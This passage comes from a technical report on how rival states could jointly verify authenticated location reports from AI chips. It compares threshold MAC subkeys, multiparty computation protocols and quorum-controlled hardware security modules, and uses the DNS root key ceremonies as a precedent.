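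In a 3-of-5 scheme, each subkey is held by three states. There is one subkey for each of the ten possible trios, and each state belongs to six trios, so it holds six subkeys. A and B together hold nine subkeys and lack only s_CDE, which C, D or E can use on their behalf.

Any t states can compute the tag, and no smaller number can forge it. For any t − 1 states, the remaining n − t + 1 form a group with a subkey that none of the t − 1 holds. Without that subkey's output, the tag looks random to the t − 1 states, so they cannot forge it. Each group of n − t + 1 leaves out only t − 1 states, so it must include at least one of any t states. Any t states together therefore hold every subkey needed to compute the tag.

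The number of subkeys grows quickly:

| Rule | Subkeys in the chip | Subkeys per state | Key storage in the chip at 256 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 3 | 2 | 96 bytes |
| 3-of-5 | 10 | 6 | 320 bytes |
| 5-of-9 | 126 | 70 | about 4 kilobytes |
| 8-of-15 | 6,435 | 3,432 | about 206 kilobytes |

A cleverer allocation cannot reduce these numbers. Every set of t − 1 states must lack some subkey. Two different sets of that size cannot lack the same one, because together they contain at least t states, who must be able to compute the tag. So each set needs a missing subkey of its own, and 15 states have 6,435 sets of seven. Naor and colleagues consider the method reasonable when the threshold is small, and give the example of 50 servers with a threshold of four, which takes 19,600 subkeys. (They put each server's part at 4,606, but their own formula gives 18,424.)

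The chip needs far fewer subkeys if the treaty tolerates a gap between the number of states that can always check and the number that can never forge. Micali and Sidney's original version allows this. If any eight of 15 states must be able to check, but the treaty requires only that no three can forge, then by their bounds the chip needs at least 13 subkeys, and some arrangement with 80 would work. But some groups of four to seven states could forge and others could not, depending on which subkeys they held. Governments might find that hard to accept, since each would want to know which of its rivals need only one more partner to forge.

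### What the chip has to do

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chip hashes its report once, runs F on the short result under each of ten subkeys, and XORs the outputs. Even under an 8-of-15 rule, a chip that can do a million short MAC computations per second would need only about six milliseconds per report. Storing the subkeys is harder, because the 8-of-15 rule requires 206 kilobytes of secret memory, which is a lot to protect against someone who cuts the chip open.

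A 3-of-5 split uses 64 fewer bytes of tags and 160 more bytes of key storage than a separate key for each of five states, but neither difference matters much. With separate keys, each theft exposes only one state, whereas with the split a spy can deceive nobody until the thefts cover three states, and can then deceive all five. A set of subkeys stolen in 2028 would still be useful to the spy in 2038, because Naor and colleagues knew of no way to renew subkeys as one renews Shamir's shares, and the subkeys in a finished chip may be impossible to change anyway.

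Each group can derive its subkeys for all the chips from one master subkey, as a single checker would. The states don't need a dealer, because in Micali and Sidney's procedure one member of each group draws the subkey and sends it to the group's other members. Every member then signs it so that nobody can later claim to have received something different.

A chip with room for only one key could derive all ten subkeys from it, if its firmware allows. States would have to trust the installer just as they do when the chip derives separate keys. A chip that can compute only one ordinary MAC could be set up as Micali and Sidney propose for key escrow, the arrangement behind Clipper. They apply the shared function to the chip's serial number and use the output as the chip's only key. The chip computes its MAC with that key, and any t states can work out the key when they want to check a report.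 Doing so reveals nothing about other chips, but anyone who learns the key can forge that chip's reports from then on. This would suit a rare, decisive check after which the chip gets a new key or leaves service, but not daily reports.

Rival governments may also disagree about which function F to trust. For a protocol that tracks warheads, Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combined American and Russian hash functions so that the result is sound if either of them is. To get the same guarantee here, each trio would need a key for each function, and the chip would XOR twenty outputs instead of ten. Using an American function with half of the subkeys and a Russian one with the rest would make matters worse. A and B lack only s_CDE, so they could forge if the function used with s_CDE turned out to be weak, however good the other one is.

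### DiSE and EQuADiSE

Most later work on such shared functions concerns encryption, but the core operation is the same. *DiSE* (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2018) uses the functions of Naor and colleagues to let a group of servers encrypt and decrypt data with a key that none of them holds. Its fastest version, which uses only symmetric cryptography, reached up to a million operations per second, or answered in under a millisecond with up to 18 servers. A million chips reporting once a day would produce about twelve reports per second. Messages take longer to travel between capitals than between servers in a laboratory, but states could check many reports in one exchange, so speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

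DiSE also shows how easily a joint scheme can go wrong. *Trustless Distributed Symmetric-key Encryption* (Le Mouël, Godon and colleagues, 2024) reports that later researchers found flaws in DiSE's implementations and shortcomings in its definitions of security. Its set-up also relies on a trusted third party, which is natural when one company owns all the servers but awkward when the participants distrust one another. Its proofs assume an attacker who chooses all the victims at the start, whereas an intelligence service is more likely to penetrate one ministry and use what it learns to choose the next. *Adaptively secure Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption* (Mukherjee, 2020) extends the proofs to such attackers.

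Mukherjee used a different function, taken from Naor and colleagues' paper, and Le Mouël and colleagues used the same one for a set-up without a trusted party. The tag is x^α, where x stands for the message and α is a secret number that the states share by Shamir's method. Each state raises x to the power of its own share, and multiplying suitable powers of the results together gives x^α. The shares stay small however many states there are. But the function's security depends on a problem related to the discrete logarithm problem, so a quantum computer would break it. Dey and Mukherjee (2025) decrypted more than 6,000 records per second with a later scheme, HiSE, but a quantum computer would break that too, because it uses special maps on elliptic curves. For chips that have to resist quantum computers, these schemes therefore lack the main advantage of a MAC.

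*EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) presents a version of DiSE meant to fix both problems. According to the paper, every earlier version that protected against step-by-step corruption either could be broken by a quantum computer or needed exponentially more resources as parties joined. The resources the new version needs grow only in proportion to the number of parties. In the paper's experiments, it also completed more encryptions and decryptions per second than all previous versions, including those that a quantum computer would break.

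EQuADiSE gets this from a lattice problem called Module Learning with Rounding. Roughly, the function multiplies the secret key by public numbers and rounds off the last digits, and an attacker cannot recover the key from the rounded results. Functions of this family are almost additive, meaning that the output under the sum of two keys is close to the sum of the outputs under each key. Pieces of a key can therefore be used separately and their outputs added, which does not work with HMAC. Fifteen states could share one lattice key instead of 6,435 subkeys.

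The saving is hard to use here, however, because ML-DSA signatures also rely on lattice problems, so a mathematical advance against lattices could well weaken both ML-DSA and EQuADiSE's function. States that trust lattices enough to build that function into their chips could have the chips sign with ML-DSA instead, which needs no joint checking. If the states do not trust lattices, they must use either subkeys, which are practical for small groups, or the long polynomial keys.

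### How a joint check can produce a forgery

So far the proofs cover states that try to forge alone, but a state can also get honest states to help it. Suppose the rule is 2-of-3 and state A invents a report that a chip is in a forbidden laboratory.

1. A attaches an arbitrary tag, 0000, and asks B to help check the report.
2. A computes the outputs under its own subkeys, s_AB and s_AC, and gets 1110 and 0100.
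3. B returns the output under s_BC, which is 0011.
4. The XOR of the three is 1001. Since this differs from 0000, both states agree that the report is false.

But A now knows that 1001 is the valid tag for its invented report, because B followed the procedure and supplied the missing piece. A can replace 0000 with 1001 and show the result to C, who cannot tell from the tag that the report is fake.

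Ebrahimi's *Security Strengthening of Threshold Symmetric Schemes* describes this leak. The paper defines a threshold MAC as one that several parties both produce and verify jointly, and any shared pseudorandom function yields one. While designing an encryption scheme, Ebrahimi considered protecting the encrypted text with such a MAC, but found that a corrupt party could learn a valid tag for a text of its choice by asking the others to verify a false tag for that text. Ebrahimi therefore replaced the MAC with a signature, which each party can check without help.

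A proof that a threshold MAC is secure does not rule out the leak. Ebrahimi criticises a 2002 model for assuming that the referee of the security game sees every tag the attacker obtains, since a corrupt party could start a computation and keep the result to itself. The improved definition counts the answers an attacker has received from honest parties. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one corrupt state needs answers from two honest states to complete a tag. If it has received ten answers, it may have five valid tags, and only a sixth counts as a forgery. This definition suits a company whose servers are supposed to make tags on request, but under a treaty only the chip is supposed to make tags, so the first one a state obtains this way is already a forgery.

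Multiparty computation can remove the leak by letting the states learn only whether a tag is valid. With partial tags, timing rules have to ensure that a state learns a valid tag only when it is too late to use it.

Each state should contribute a random number to the challenge, because if A chose the challenge alone, it could repeat an old one for which it had already learned a tag. Every state first publishes a hash of its number and reveals the number only after all the hashes are published, so the last state cannot adapt its number to the others. The chip includes the combined challenge in its report, so a tag that A learns for one challenge will not work for a later one.

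A could still use the tag today by resubmitting the invented report with 1001 attached. The states therefore number the requests and accept only one submission for each number. They also record the report and its tag before anyone releases a partial tag, and check the report only against the recorded tag. In the example, the record would contain 0000, so A would learn 1001 too late to use it.

Even with the chip's tag on record, A can still lie about its part after B reveals 0011. B cannot compute the output under s_AC, so it relies on A for it. The true value is 0100, but if A sends 1101, B's XOR comes to 0000, which matches the tag on record, and B accepts the false report. To prevent this, each state should hash its partial tags together with a random number and publish the result before any state reveals its partial tags. A would then have to choose its false value without knowing B's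 value, and with 128-bit tags it would have no realistic chance of guessing right.

These rules protect the states that take part, but they don't help an arbitrator who sees only a report and a valid tag, because A may have obtained that tag in a failed check. The arbitrator also needs the record showing that the tag was on file before the partial tags were released, and a reason to trust that record. The states could sign each entry. Although the scheme was designed to avoid signatures, they are easier to maintain here because governments can replace a signature method that looks weak on their own servers, but not on chips already running in a rival's data centre.

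### Using the rules to block a real report

A state that wants to protect a violator can use the defences to block genuine reports. If the states accept only one submission for each request, A can submit rubbish as soon as the request goes out. The rubbish fails but uses up the request's number, so the others have to refuse the chip's genuine report when it arrives. A can do this every day. It may claim that it only passed on what it received, and the others may be unable to tell whether A or the host made the substitution.

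A better rule gives each state, rather than the whole group, one entry per request. The host sends the chip's report to all five states, and each enters the version it received. They close the list at a deadline, before exchanging partial tags for every version on it. A's meaningless entry fails and the genuine report passes. If A enters a carefully invented report, A will learn the valid tag for it, but only after the list has closed. The states compute at most five tags per request instead of one, and A cannot force them to compute more.

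A can also refuse to reveal the random number it promised for the challenge. The others can leave that number out, since each state needs only its own contribution to know that the challenge is new. Refusing to supply partial tags also achieves little. Under a 3-of-5 rule, two other states hold a copy of each of A's subkeys, so any three cooperative states can finish without A.

Sending wrong partial tags causes more trouble, since one wrong value makes a genuine report look false. Micali and Sidney offer several remedies. If enough states are honest, they can accept the majority value for each subkey. For example, when four of five states answer truthfully, at least two of the three holders of every subkey give the right value. Otherwise, a state can give a zero-knowledge proof that, without revealing its subkey, shows it used the one its group signed at the start. These proofs are laborious,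 but the states need them only when the values disagree.

For a small group, the checker can use a simpler method, which Micali and Sidney suggest for recovering escrowed keys, and try every combination of the conflicting values. Under a 3-of-5 rule there are ten subkeys with at most three candidate values each, so there are at most 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, which a computer can try in a fraction of a second. If three of the states answered honestly, one combination consists entirely of true values and matches the tag of a genuine report. Because the liars had to commit to their values in advance, the chance that any combination matches the tag of a false report is negligible. Fifteen states would have 6,435 subkeys, which is too many for this method, so they would have to use majorities and proofs instead.

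## The case for checking tags by multiparty computation

Subkeys require a chip that can combine several outputs into one tag, and a state that collects partial tags can obtain a valid tag for a report it invented. Multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let parties compute a result from secret inputs without revealing them to one another, avoids both problems. The chip keeps a single key and a standard MAC. The states hold shares of the key, compute the correct tag in shares, and compare it with the tag the chip sent. They learn only whether the two match, so a state that submits an invented report finds out that its tag is invalid but learns nothing it could use to forge a valid one.

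### One check, gate by gate

Suppose states A, B and C want to check a chip that uses CMAC, a standard MAC built from the AES cipher. Each bit x of the key has three pieces, x1, x2 and x3, whose XOR is x. A holds x1 and x2, B holds x2 and x3, and C holds x3 and x1. A single state always lacks one piece and so knows nothing about the key, but any two states have all three. They check a report in four steps:

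1. The chip sends all three states its tag and its report, which contains their challenges.
2. Each state hashes the report to 32 bytes. The report is not secret, so each state can do this alone.
3. Together, the states compute the CMAC of the hash under the shared key, and end up with shares of the correct tag.
4. They test whether the correct tag equals the chip's tag, and reveal only the answer.

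The chip has to hash its report too, but computing the tag over the hash saves the states a lot of work. CMAC runs AES once for every 16 bytes, and each run needs the result of the one before. A 1,024-byte report would take 64 joint runs in a row, while its hash takes two.

For step 3, the states treat AES as a circuit of XOR and AND gates. For an XOR gate, each state XORs the pieces it holds. AND gates take more work. Suppose x and y are both 1, the pieces of x are 1, 1 and 1, and the pieces of y are 0, 1 and 0. For single bits, AND is the same as multiplication, so the states need the XOR of all nine products of a piece of x and a piece of y. A holds pieces 1 and 2 of both, so it computes x1y2, x2y1 and x2y2, which are 1, 0 and 1, and XORs them to get 0. B does the same with x2y3, x3y2 and x3y3 and gets 1. C takes the remaining three products and gets 0. The XOR of 0, 1 and 0 is 1, which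 equals x AND y.

Nobody may see that answer, since it could reveal something about the key. The states therefore use three random bits that cancel out when XORed together. Each state XORs its result with one of these bits and sends the masked result to one neighbour. Every state then holds two of the three pieces again and can go on to the next gate.

*Symphony* (Pohle, 2026), a talk at a workshop held by the US standards institute NIST, describes this method and a shortcut for AES. The S-box, which replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, is the only part of AES that requires the states to exchange messages. Before the check, the states create shares of a random position r and of a list that has a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. During the check, they reveal the sum of the secret byte and r, which keeps the byte hidden, and use the list to pick out shares of the right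 table entry without any state learning which entry it is.

### An answer of one bit

The simplest way to compare tags, subtracting the submitted tag from the correct one and revealing the difference, would let a state forge reports. In the earlier example with remainders after division by 101, the correct tag on the invented report "in Shanghai" was 94. If A submitted that report with the tag 90, the states would reveal a difference of 4, and A could add 4 to 90 to get the correct tag.

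To prevent this, the states multiply the difference by a random number that none of them knows. If the difference is 4 and the random number is 50, they reveal only 99, the remainder when 4 × 50 = 200 is divided by 101. The result is always 0 when the tags match and random when they differ, so 99 is equally likely for every non-zero difference. With 128-bit tags, a bad tag has one chance in 2^128 of passing, which happens if the random number is 0.

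Since a failed check reveals nothing useful, the states no longer have to commit to partial tags, although they still need fresh challenges.

*Symphony* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2026), the written plan behind Pohle's talk, proposes a software package that computes standard MACs among three parties. The package will deliver the tag openly or in shares, but the plan lists no operation for verifying one, so the three states would have to add the comparison themselves. The plan also lets the parties send a result to an outsider, so an arbitrator could receive the verdict directly from the states. The arbitrator would still have to believe that no two of them had conspired.

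### The delay between distant capitals

Some gates depend on the results of earlier gates, so the states have to work in rounds. In each round, every state sends its messages and waits for the others'. If a message takes 100 milliseconds to travel from one capital to another, ten rounds take at least a second.

The number of rounds depends heavily on the MAC. Pohle gives one to three rounds for an AES S-box, depending on how much the states prepare in advance, and AES with a 256-bit key goes through its S-boxes 14 times. SHA-256 takes about 1,600 rounds for each block of data, because its additions carry digits from one position to the next. The newer SHA-3 takes 24. For a 32-byte hash of a report, this gives:

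| MAC | Rounds per check | Data each state sends | Delay at 100 ms per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC with SHA-256 | about 3,200 | 5.6 kilobytes | over 5 minutes |
| CMAC with AES-256, least data | 84 | 1.1 kilobytes | 8.4 seconds |
| CMAC with AES-256, fewest rounds | 28 | 2.1 kilobytes | 2.8 seconds |
| KMAC, based on SHA-3 | 24 | 4.8 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |

These figures leave out the steps that depend only on the key, which the states can do once per chip, storing the results in shares. Comparing the tags and detecting cheating would add perhaps one to three seconds.

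GMAC, another standard MAC, could be faster still. It resembles the simple MAC xm + y, with a secret multiplier derived from the key in place of x, and y computed by applying AES to a number that the chip never repeats. If the states know that number in advance, they can compute y before the report arrives. They can then multiply the public report by their shares without exchanging any messages, so only the comparison remains. But as with the simple MAC, two tags made with the same number reveal the secret multiplier, so a host that could reset the chip's counter could alter later reports undetected.

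Garbled circuits avoid most of the rounds by sending more data. One party, the garbler, gives every wire in the circuit two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each possible pair of input labels. A second party, the evaluator, receives one label for each input and can decrypt exactly one output label at every gate. It doesn't learn whether that label stands for 0 or 1, and it can work through the whole circuit without sending a message.

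*MAESTRO* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2025), a paper on joint AES computation, reports that a three-party garbled circuit for one run of AES-128 takes about 77 kilobytes, compared with 400 bytes for the paper's most data-efficient secret-sharing protocol. At the same number of bytes per gate, HMAC with SHA-256 would take about 670 kilobytes per check, but the delay would be less than a second, compared with more than five minutes using secret sharing. The shorter delay makes garbled circuits the better choice for chips that can only compute that MAC.

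In a 2017 paper, *Global-Scale Secure Multiparty Computation*, Wang, Ranellucci and Katz calculated that a round-by-round protocol for SHA-256 between the United States and Europe would spend 300 seconds waiting for messages, at 75 milliseconds for each of 4,000 steps. They instead had all the parties jointly build a garbled circuit, using a protocol that stays secure even if all but one of them cheat. In an experiment with 14 parties in 14 cities on five continents, one AES computation took 20.3 seconds, but only a quarter of a second of that came after the parties had entered their inputs. Governments could do the earlier work before asking the chip for a report.

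For routine checks, delay matters less than the number of reports the states can process together. A thousand reports need no more rounds than one, because each message can carry the bits for all of them. Batching doesn't shorten the wait for a single urgent report, but a daily check of a chip's location can wait a few seconds.

### How fast joint computation has become

Araki, Barak and colleagues (2016), in *Demo*, reported that three parties could jointly compute AES more than 1.3 million times per second. That was enough to support 35,000 logins per second in Kerberos, a login system whose central server normally holds every user's key. However, the protocol guaranteed security only against "semi-honest" parties, which follow the procedure but try to learn secrets from what they see. Governments that suspect one another of forgery also need protection against parties that send false messages.

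MAESTRO provides this protection. On a fast local network, its highest-throughput version computed 48,924 AES-128 blocks per second with safeguards against a cheating server and 729,822 without them. On a simulated connection of 50 megabits per second with a 100-millisecond round trip, it computed 6,073 with the safeguards and 11,590 without, so over long distances they only halve the speed. Nearly all of this throughput comes from batching, since a single AES computation would take at least a second and a half on that connection. With the safeguards, three servers on that connection could check a million chips in about eight minutes using CMAC with AES-256.

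*Secure Lookup Tables* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes MAESTRO's table lookups as the state of the art for computing AES among three parties when at most one is dishonest. Comparable figures for HMAC are harder to find. The Symphony team builds on MAESTRO's code and plans to support CMAC, GMAC, HMAC and KMAC, but as of January 2026 it had not finished the code for any of them.

The car-sharing system in *HERMES* (Symeonidis, Rotaru and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a complete application. Several servers hold shares of a car's secret key and jointly produce a digital token that lets a customer open the car. Organisations with conflicting interests, such as a users' union, a car maker and an authority, would run the servers. Producing a token for an owner with one car took 30.3 milliseconds with AES and an AES-based MAC, and 1.83 milliseconds with MiMC, a cipher designed for multiparty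 computation.

HERMES also applies its MAC after the servers have encrypted the data and revealed the ciphertext, because computing a MAC on secret data was much slower. Hashing the public report before the joint part of a chip check saves work for the same reason.

Servers in rival capitals would not reach these speeds. HERMES assumes semi-honest servers and links of up to 10 gigabits per second. MiMC would also be a poor fit for long distances, since Morita and colleagues estimate that it needs about eight times as many rounds as AES. Cryptographers have also studied it much less. HERMES also lets the car maker keep a copy of every key, which rival states could not allow a chip maker to do.

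### Proving what a website sent

TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, has the same problem as a chip with a MAC, because the browser and the server share session keys. A customer who saves a page from a bank can't prove that the bank sent it, because the customer's computer could have produced the same authenticated data. TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a 2020 protocol from researchers at Cornell University, solve this by splitting the browser's keys between the customer and a checker.

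*A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes how a customer and a checker, called the notary, can split a session key. The server sends its public key to the customer, who forwards it to the notary. The customer and the notary each create a public key, and the customer sends the server the sum of the two. The server completes the connection as it would with any browser. The customer and the notary each end up with a share of the session secret, and neither learns the whole key. They then use MPC to encrypt and decrypt messages and to compute MACs.

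The server corresponds to the chip. It holds the whole key, computes an ordinary MAC and needs no changes. The customer and the notary correspond to two rival states, and neither can forge the server's data alone. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) claims this holds even if the customer is malicious. The customer and the notary could forge anything together, so an outsider who relies on the notary has to trust that the two did not conspire.

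Session keys make the job easier because they last for only one connection. In DECO, the checker can safely reveal its share of the MAC key once the customer has committed to the server's messages, because the key will never protect another message. A chip's key stays in use for years, so a state could not safely reveal its share.

Communication accounts for most of the overhead of multiparty computation. In an illustration by TLSNotary (2026), a run that takes 2 seconds on one machine might take 30 seconds over a slow home connection. The January 2026 version of the TLSNotary software was 8 to 16% faster than its predecessor over simulated cable, fibre and mobile connections. PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops the software, planned a production-ready release for the second half of 2026 and had paused work on support for TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS.

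TLSNotary also has a faster "proxy mode" that does not use MPC. The checker relays the traffic and records what the server sends, while the customer holds the full session keys. This is safe only if the customer cannot insert data between the server and the checker. A host state controls the cables around a chip in its territory, so verifying states could not use this method if the host held a copy of the chip's key.

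The comparison with TLSNotary doesn't extend to quantum resistance, because TLSNotary sets up its shared key with elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. A chip's key can be in place from the start, but two states checking the chip's tags would still need public-key methods for the multiparty computation itself.

### Two states need more than three do

In the three-state example, for every product of two pieces, some state held both factors, so the states could compute an AND gate using only random bits and messages. If only A and B share the key, A holds x1 and y1, B holds x2 and y2, and neither can compute x1y2 alone.

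The usual solution is oblivious transfer. A picks a random bit r and offers B two values, r and r XOR x1. B takes the first if y2 is 0 and the second if y2 is 1. The protocol ensures that B learns only the value it chose and that A doesn't learn which one that was. The XOR of r and B's value is x1y2, so the two states now hold shares of the product.

Nobody knows how to build oblivious transfer from ciphers and hash functions alone. But once two parties have a few such transfers, they can use symmetric cryptography to produce millions more. In *MiniMPC*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a package that takes this approach and remains secure if all but one party cheat. They plan to test it with at least 32 parties. They leave the initial transfers outside the package, so users can base them on the Diffie–Hellman problem, which a quantum computer could solve, or on a lattice problem.

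States that chose MACs because they distrust lattices gain little from the second option. If the lattice method proved weak, a state that recorded its exchanges with a rival in 2028 could break the transfers in 2038 and work out the rival's share of a key that the chip still uses. Replacing the method on their servers after the recording would not prevent this.

A trusted dealer could replace the oblivious transfers by giving the two states matching random data on disks. The dealer doesn't need to know the chip's key or take part in any check, but if it gave one state a copy of the other's data, that state could recover the key. Two rivals that can agree on a dealer might do better to make it a third holder of the key.

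With three states, at most one of which cheats, the MPC itself needs no public-key cryptography, but it does need private, authenticated links between each pair of states. Morita and colleagues plan to protect Symphony's links with TLS, using either certificates or secrets the parties exchanged beforehand. A quantum computer could threaten links that use certificates, and a spy who read all the messages could then recover the key. If diplomats carry keys between capitals instead, the links can rely on symmetric encryption.

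Montagna, von Willich and colleagues (2024) show how this works for larger networks in *The Distributed Symmetric Key Establishment (DSKE) Protocol*, an expired internet draft written partly by a vendor. Several independent hubs deliver random data to every user on physical devices, and any two users can later combine it into a key that no small group of hubs knows. Three governments could exchange disks directly, so they would not need hubs. A million daily checks using CMAC with AES-256 would produce about 2 terabytes of traffic on each link over five years. The states could fit that much random data on disks and use each bit only once, which would make the links private against any amount of computing power.

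An honest-majority protocol is secure only if fewer than half of the states conspire or lose their pieces of the key to a spy. A protocol like MiniMPC protects an honest state even if all the others conspire, but it needs oblivious transfer, which relies on the kind of mathematical assumption that MACs were supposed to avoid. Three or more rivals therefore have to trust either a majority of the governments or that assumption.

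### When a state sends false messages

In a semi-honest protocol, one state could flip a bit just before the result appears and turn "valid" into "invalid". The three-state layout makes such tampering easy to catch, because each piece a state holds is also held by one of the other two. When the states reveal a value, they compare copies. Before accepting the result, each pair also compares hashes of the messages it has seen.

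False results from AND gates are harder to spot because no other state can repeat the whole calculation. The states therefore combine all the multiplications into one equation with random coefficients, which almost certainly fails if any multiplication was wrong. Pohle explains that they can test this equation by repeatedly halving it, so the amount of data grows only with the logarithm of the number of multiplications. With the safeguards in MAESTRO's experiments, a cheating state has at most about a one in 2^37 (137 billion) chance of escaping detection. That is far higher than the chance of guessing a tag, but a failed attempt to cheat would alert the other states.

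Symphony can detect cheating but does not guarantee a result, a property cryptographers call security with abort. If a state sends something wrong, or sends nothing before a deadline, the other two stop without an answer. An ally of the accused could therefore block a genuine report by unplugging its server, although everyone would see that the check had failed. Some protocols guarantee that an honest majority can always finish, but Symphony and MiniMPC do not.

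### NIST's call for threshold schemes

Governments would probably want a public, well-studied protocol before relying on multiparty computation to check tags, and NIST has started to collect candidates. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for ways to run standard cryptography without assembling the key in one place. The call explicitly covers AES, the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, and all four MACs discussed here. The outputs must be interchangeable with those of the ordinary algorithms, so a chip would not need a special MAC. Each submission must include a proof of security against parties that actively cheat, an argument about attackers who choose which parties to corrupt as the protocol runs, and open-source code.

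By October 2026, teams had presented their plans in three rounds of talks. Most of the 60 entries on NIST's list are for signatures and public-key encryption, and only three cover standard symmetric functions: Symphony, MiniMPC and a scheme for Ascon, a cipher for small devices. MiniMPC's 14-member team includes researchers at Google and at China's State Key Laboratory of Cryptology, so specialists from two of the most likely rivals are already working on the same protocol.

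NIST had not set deadlines for the full submissions when the last talks ended. It plans a period of public analysis after they arrive, and in its call it promises reference material and possibly recommendations, but not a standard. States negotiating a treaty in the next few years would therefore have to choose their own protocol, or begin with a simpler arrangement and leave room to change the software on their servers later.

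## The case for one key inside hardware that several states control

Multiparty computation imitates a trustworthy machine that holds the key and returns only "valid" or "invalid". Rival states could instead build such a machine using a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys internally and does not release them. Banks have long used HSMs to check card PINs. The states could put the master key for all the chips into one HSM that starts only when a quorum of them agrees. A check would take a fraction of a second plus the time to send a query and receive the answer, and the chips could use any standard MAC. But the states would have to trust the device, including its manufacturer and the state that hosts it.

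### Checking tags without making them

To check a report, a state sends the HSM the chip's serial number i, the report m with its challenge, and the tag t. The HSM derives the chip's key, k_i = F(K, i), from the master key K. It then computes MAC(k_i, m), compares the result with t, and returns one bit.

An ordinary HSM would not be safe for this, because it usually makes tags as well as checking them, so any state with access could use it to make a valid tag for an invented report. PKCS #11, a common programming interface for HSMs, has separate permissions for the two operations, so engineers can disable tag-making. They also have to block indirect ways of making tags. With CMAC, for example, a state that could get the HSM to encrypt single blocks under a chip's key could assemble a tag from the results.

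Shortened tags are another danger. If the HSM lets the caller choose how many bytes of the tag to compare, a state could try all 256 values of the first byte until one passes, then repeat this for each remaining byte. It would have a full 16-byte tag after at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 queries, instead of the 2^128 guesses that a tag of that length should require. An HSM that compares bytes in order and stops at the first mismatch leaks the same information through its response time. The software should therefore accept only full-length tags and take the same time to check valid and invalid ones.

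Each custodian state would hold a smartcard that counts towards the quorum. Checking a tag doesn't help anyone forge one, so once the HSM is running, any state could be allowed to check tags alone, and no other state could block it. Starting the HSM, copying its key and changing its software need more protection, since new software could print out K. Five states might require three cards to start the device and all five to change its software, which would let any one state veto a security fix.

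A state far from the HSM also needs to know that the answer came from it. The HSM could attach a separate tag for each state, using a key it shares only with that state, or it could sign the answer, which would let an arbitrator verify the source too. As with signatures on a joint record, the states could replace the method if it began to look weak.

### The internet's root key

An international group of custodians already controls a key in roughly this way. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of signatures protects its answers. The chain begins with the root key, which the non-profit ICANN manages through its IANA service. IANA keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at sites in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

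IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a hardware security module (HSM). The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign, the US company that maintains the root zone file. Each site has its own seven officers. Another seven people hold shares of a key that protects the backups. Any five of them can recover that key, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers under 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland. Of the seven people who hold recovery shares, two are from the United States and one each is from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago.

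The officers use the key at a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed session:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. Staff from ICANN and Verisign, officers and outside auditors meet at one of the sites. The officers unlock deposit boxes that contain their smartcards.
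3. Three officers insert their cards into the HSM, one after another. The PIN for every card is 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy, so the protection comes from the card and the witnesses.
4. The participants check that the file's hash matches the one Verisign reported, and the HSM signs the keys.
5. The staff shut down the HSM, and the cards go back into sealed, numbered bags. Enough officers to form a quorum must stay for as long as the HSM is active.

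IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page links to scripts, audit logs and photographs from the ceremonies, and to independent audit reports. ICANN also streams the ceremonies live. ICANN's *Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) FY26 Q3 Management Financials* (2026) lists staff, technical audits and replacement of the key facilities among the direct costs of IANA's work. It groups these costs by type rather than by ceremony.

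Two ceremonies for the DNS root zone's key-signing key in 2020 showed how physical controls can fail. In February, Davies announced that a fault had cut off access to one of the safes in El Segundo (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020), and the ceremony was delayed by about three days. The pandemic then kept the officers who held deposit-box keys at home, so four of them sent their keys to ICANN staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The staff produced enough signatures to cover nine months instead of the usual three, because nobody knew when the officers could travel again.

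### A key that outlived its hardware

In April 2023, IANA learned that the maker of its hardware security modules (HSMs) was leaving the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) reported that the devices could not export the key to another vendor's product. IANA therefore had to create a new key in new hardware and get resolvers, the servers that look up names, to accept it across the internet. It abandoned a key it had generated in 2023, generated another in 2024 and published it in January 2025. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the reporting resolvers had adopted the new key. The key took over on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after the maker's notice. ICANN said the change had gone as planned, although some systems had reported problems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. IANA will revoke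 the old key on 11 January 2027.

States checking AI chips might not have this option, because the keys in finished chips may be impossible to change. They would need a way to move the master key, K, to a different maker's HSM. For example, each state could keep a share of K, and a new HSM could combine the shares internally. But a quorum of states could then also secretly combine their shares and obtain K.

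The replacement also changed the tamper protection. The old HSMs met Level 4, the top level of FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic devices, while IANA chose a successor designed for Level 3. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) says the main difference is Level 4's active monitoring, which erases the keys if somebody breaks into the case, even when the device is off. The monitoring needs constant power, so a dead battery can be a single point of failure. ICANN accepted Level 3 partly because it would respond to a break-in at a facility the same way with either device. That reasoning is sensible for a key that its owner can replace, but if a master key were built into a million chips, states would have good reason to choose active monitoring and keep backups in case a battery dies.

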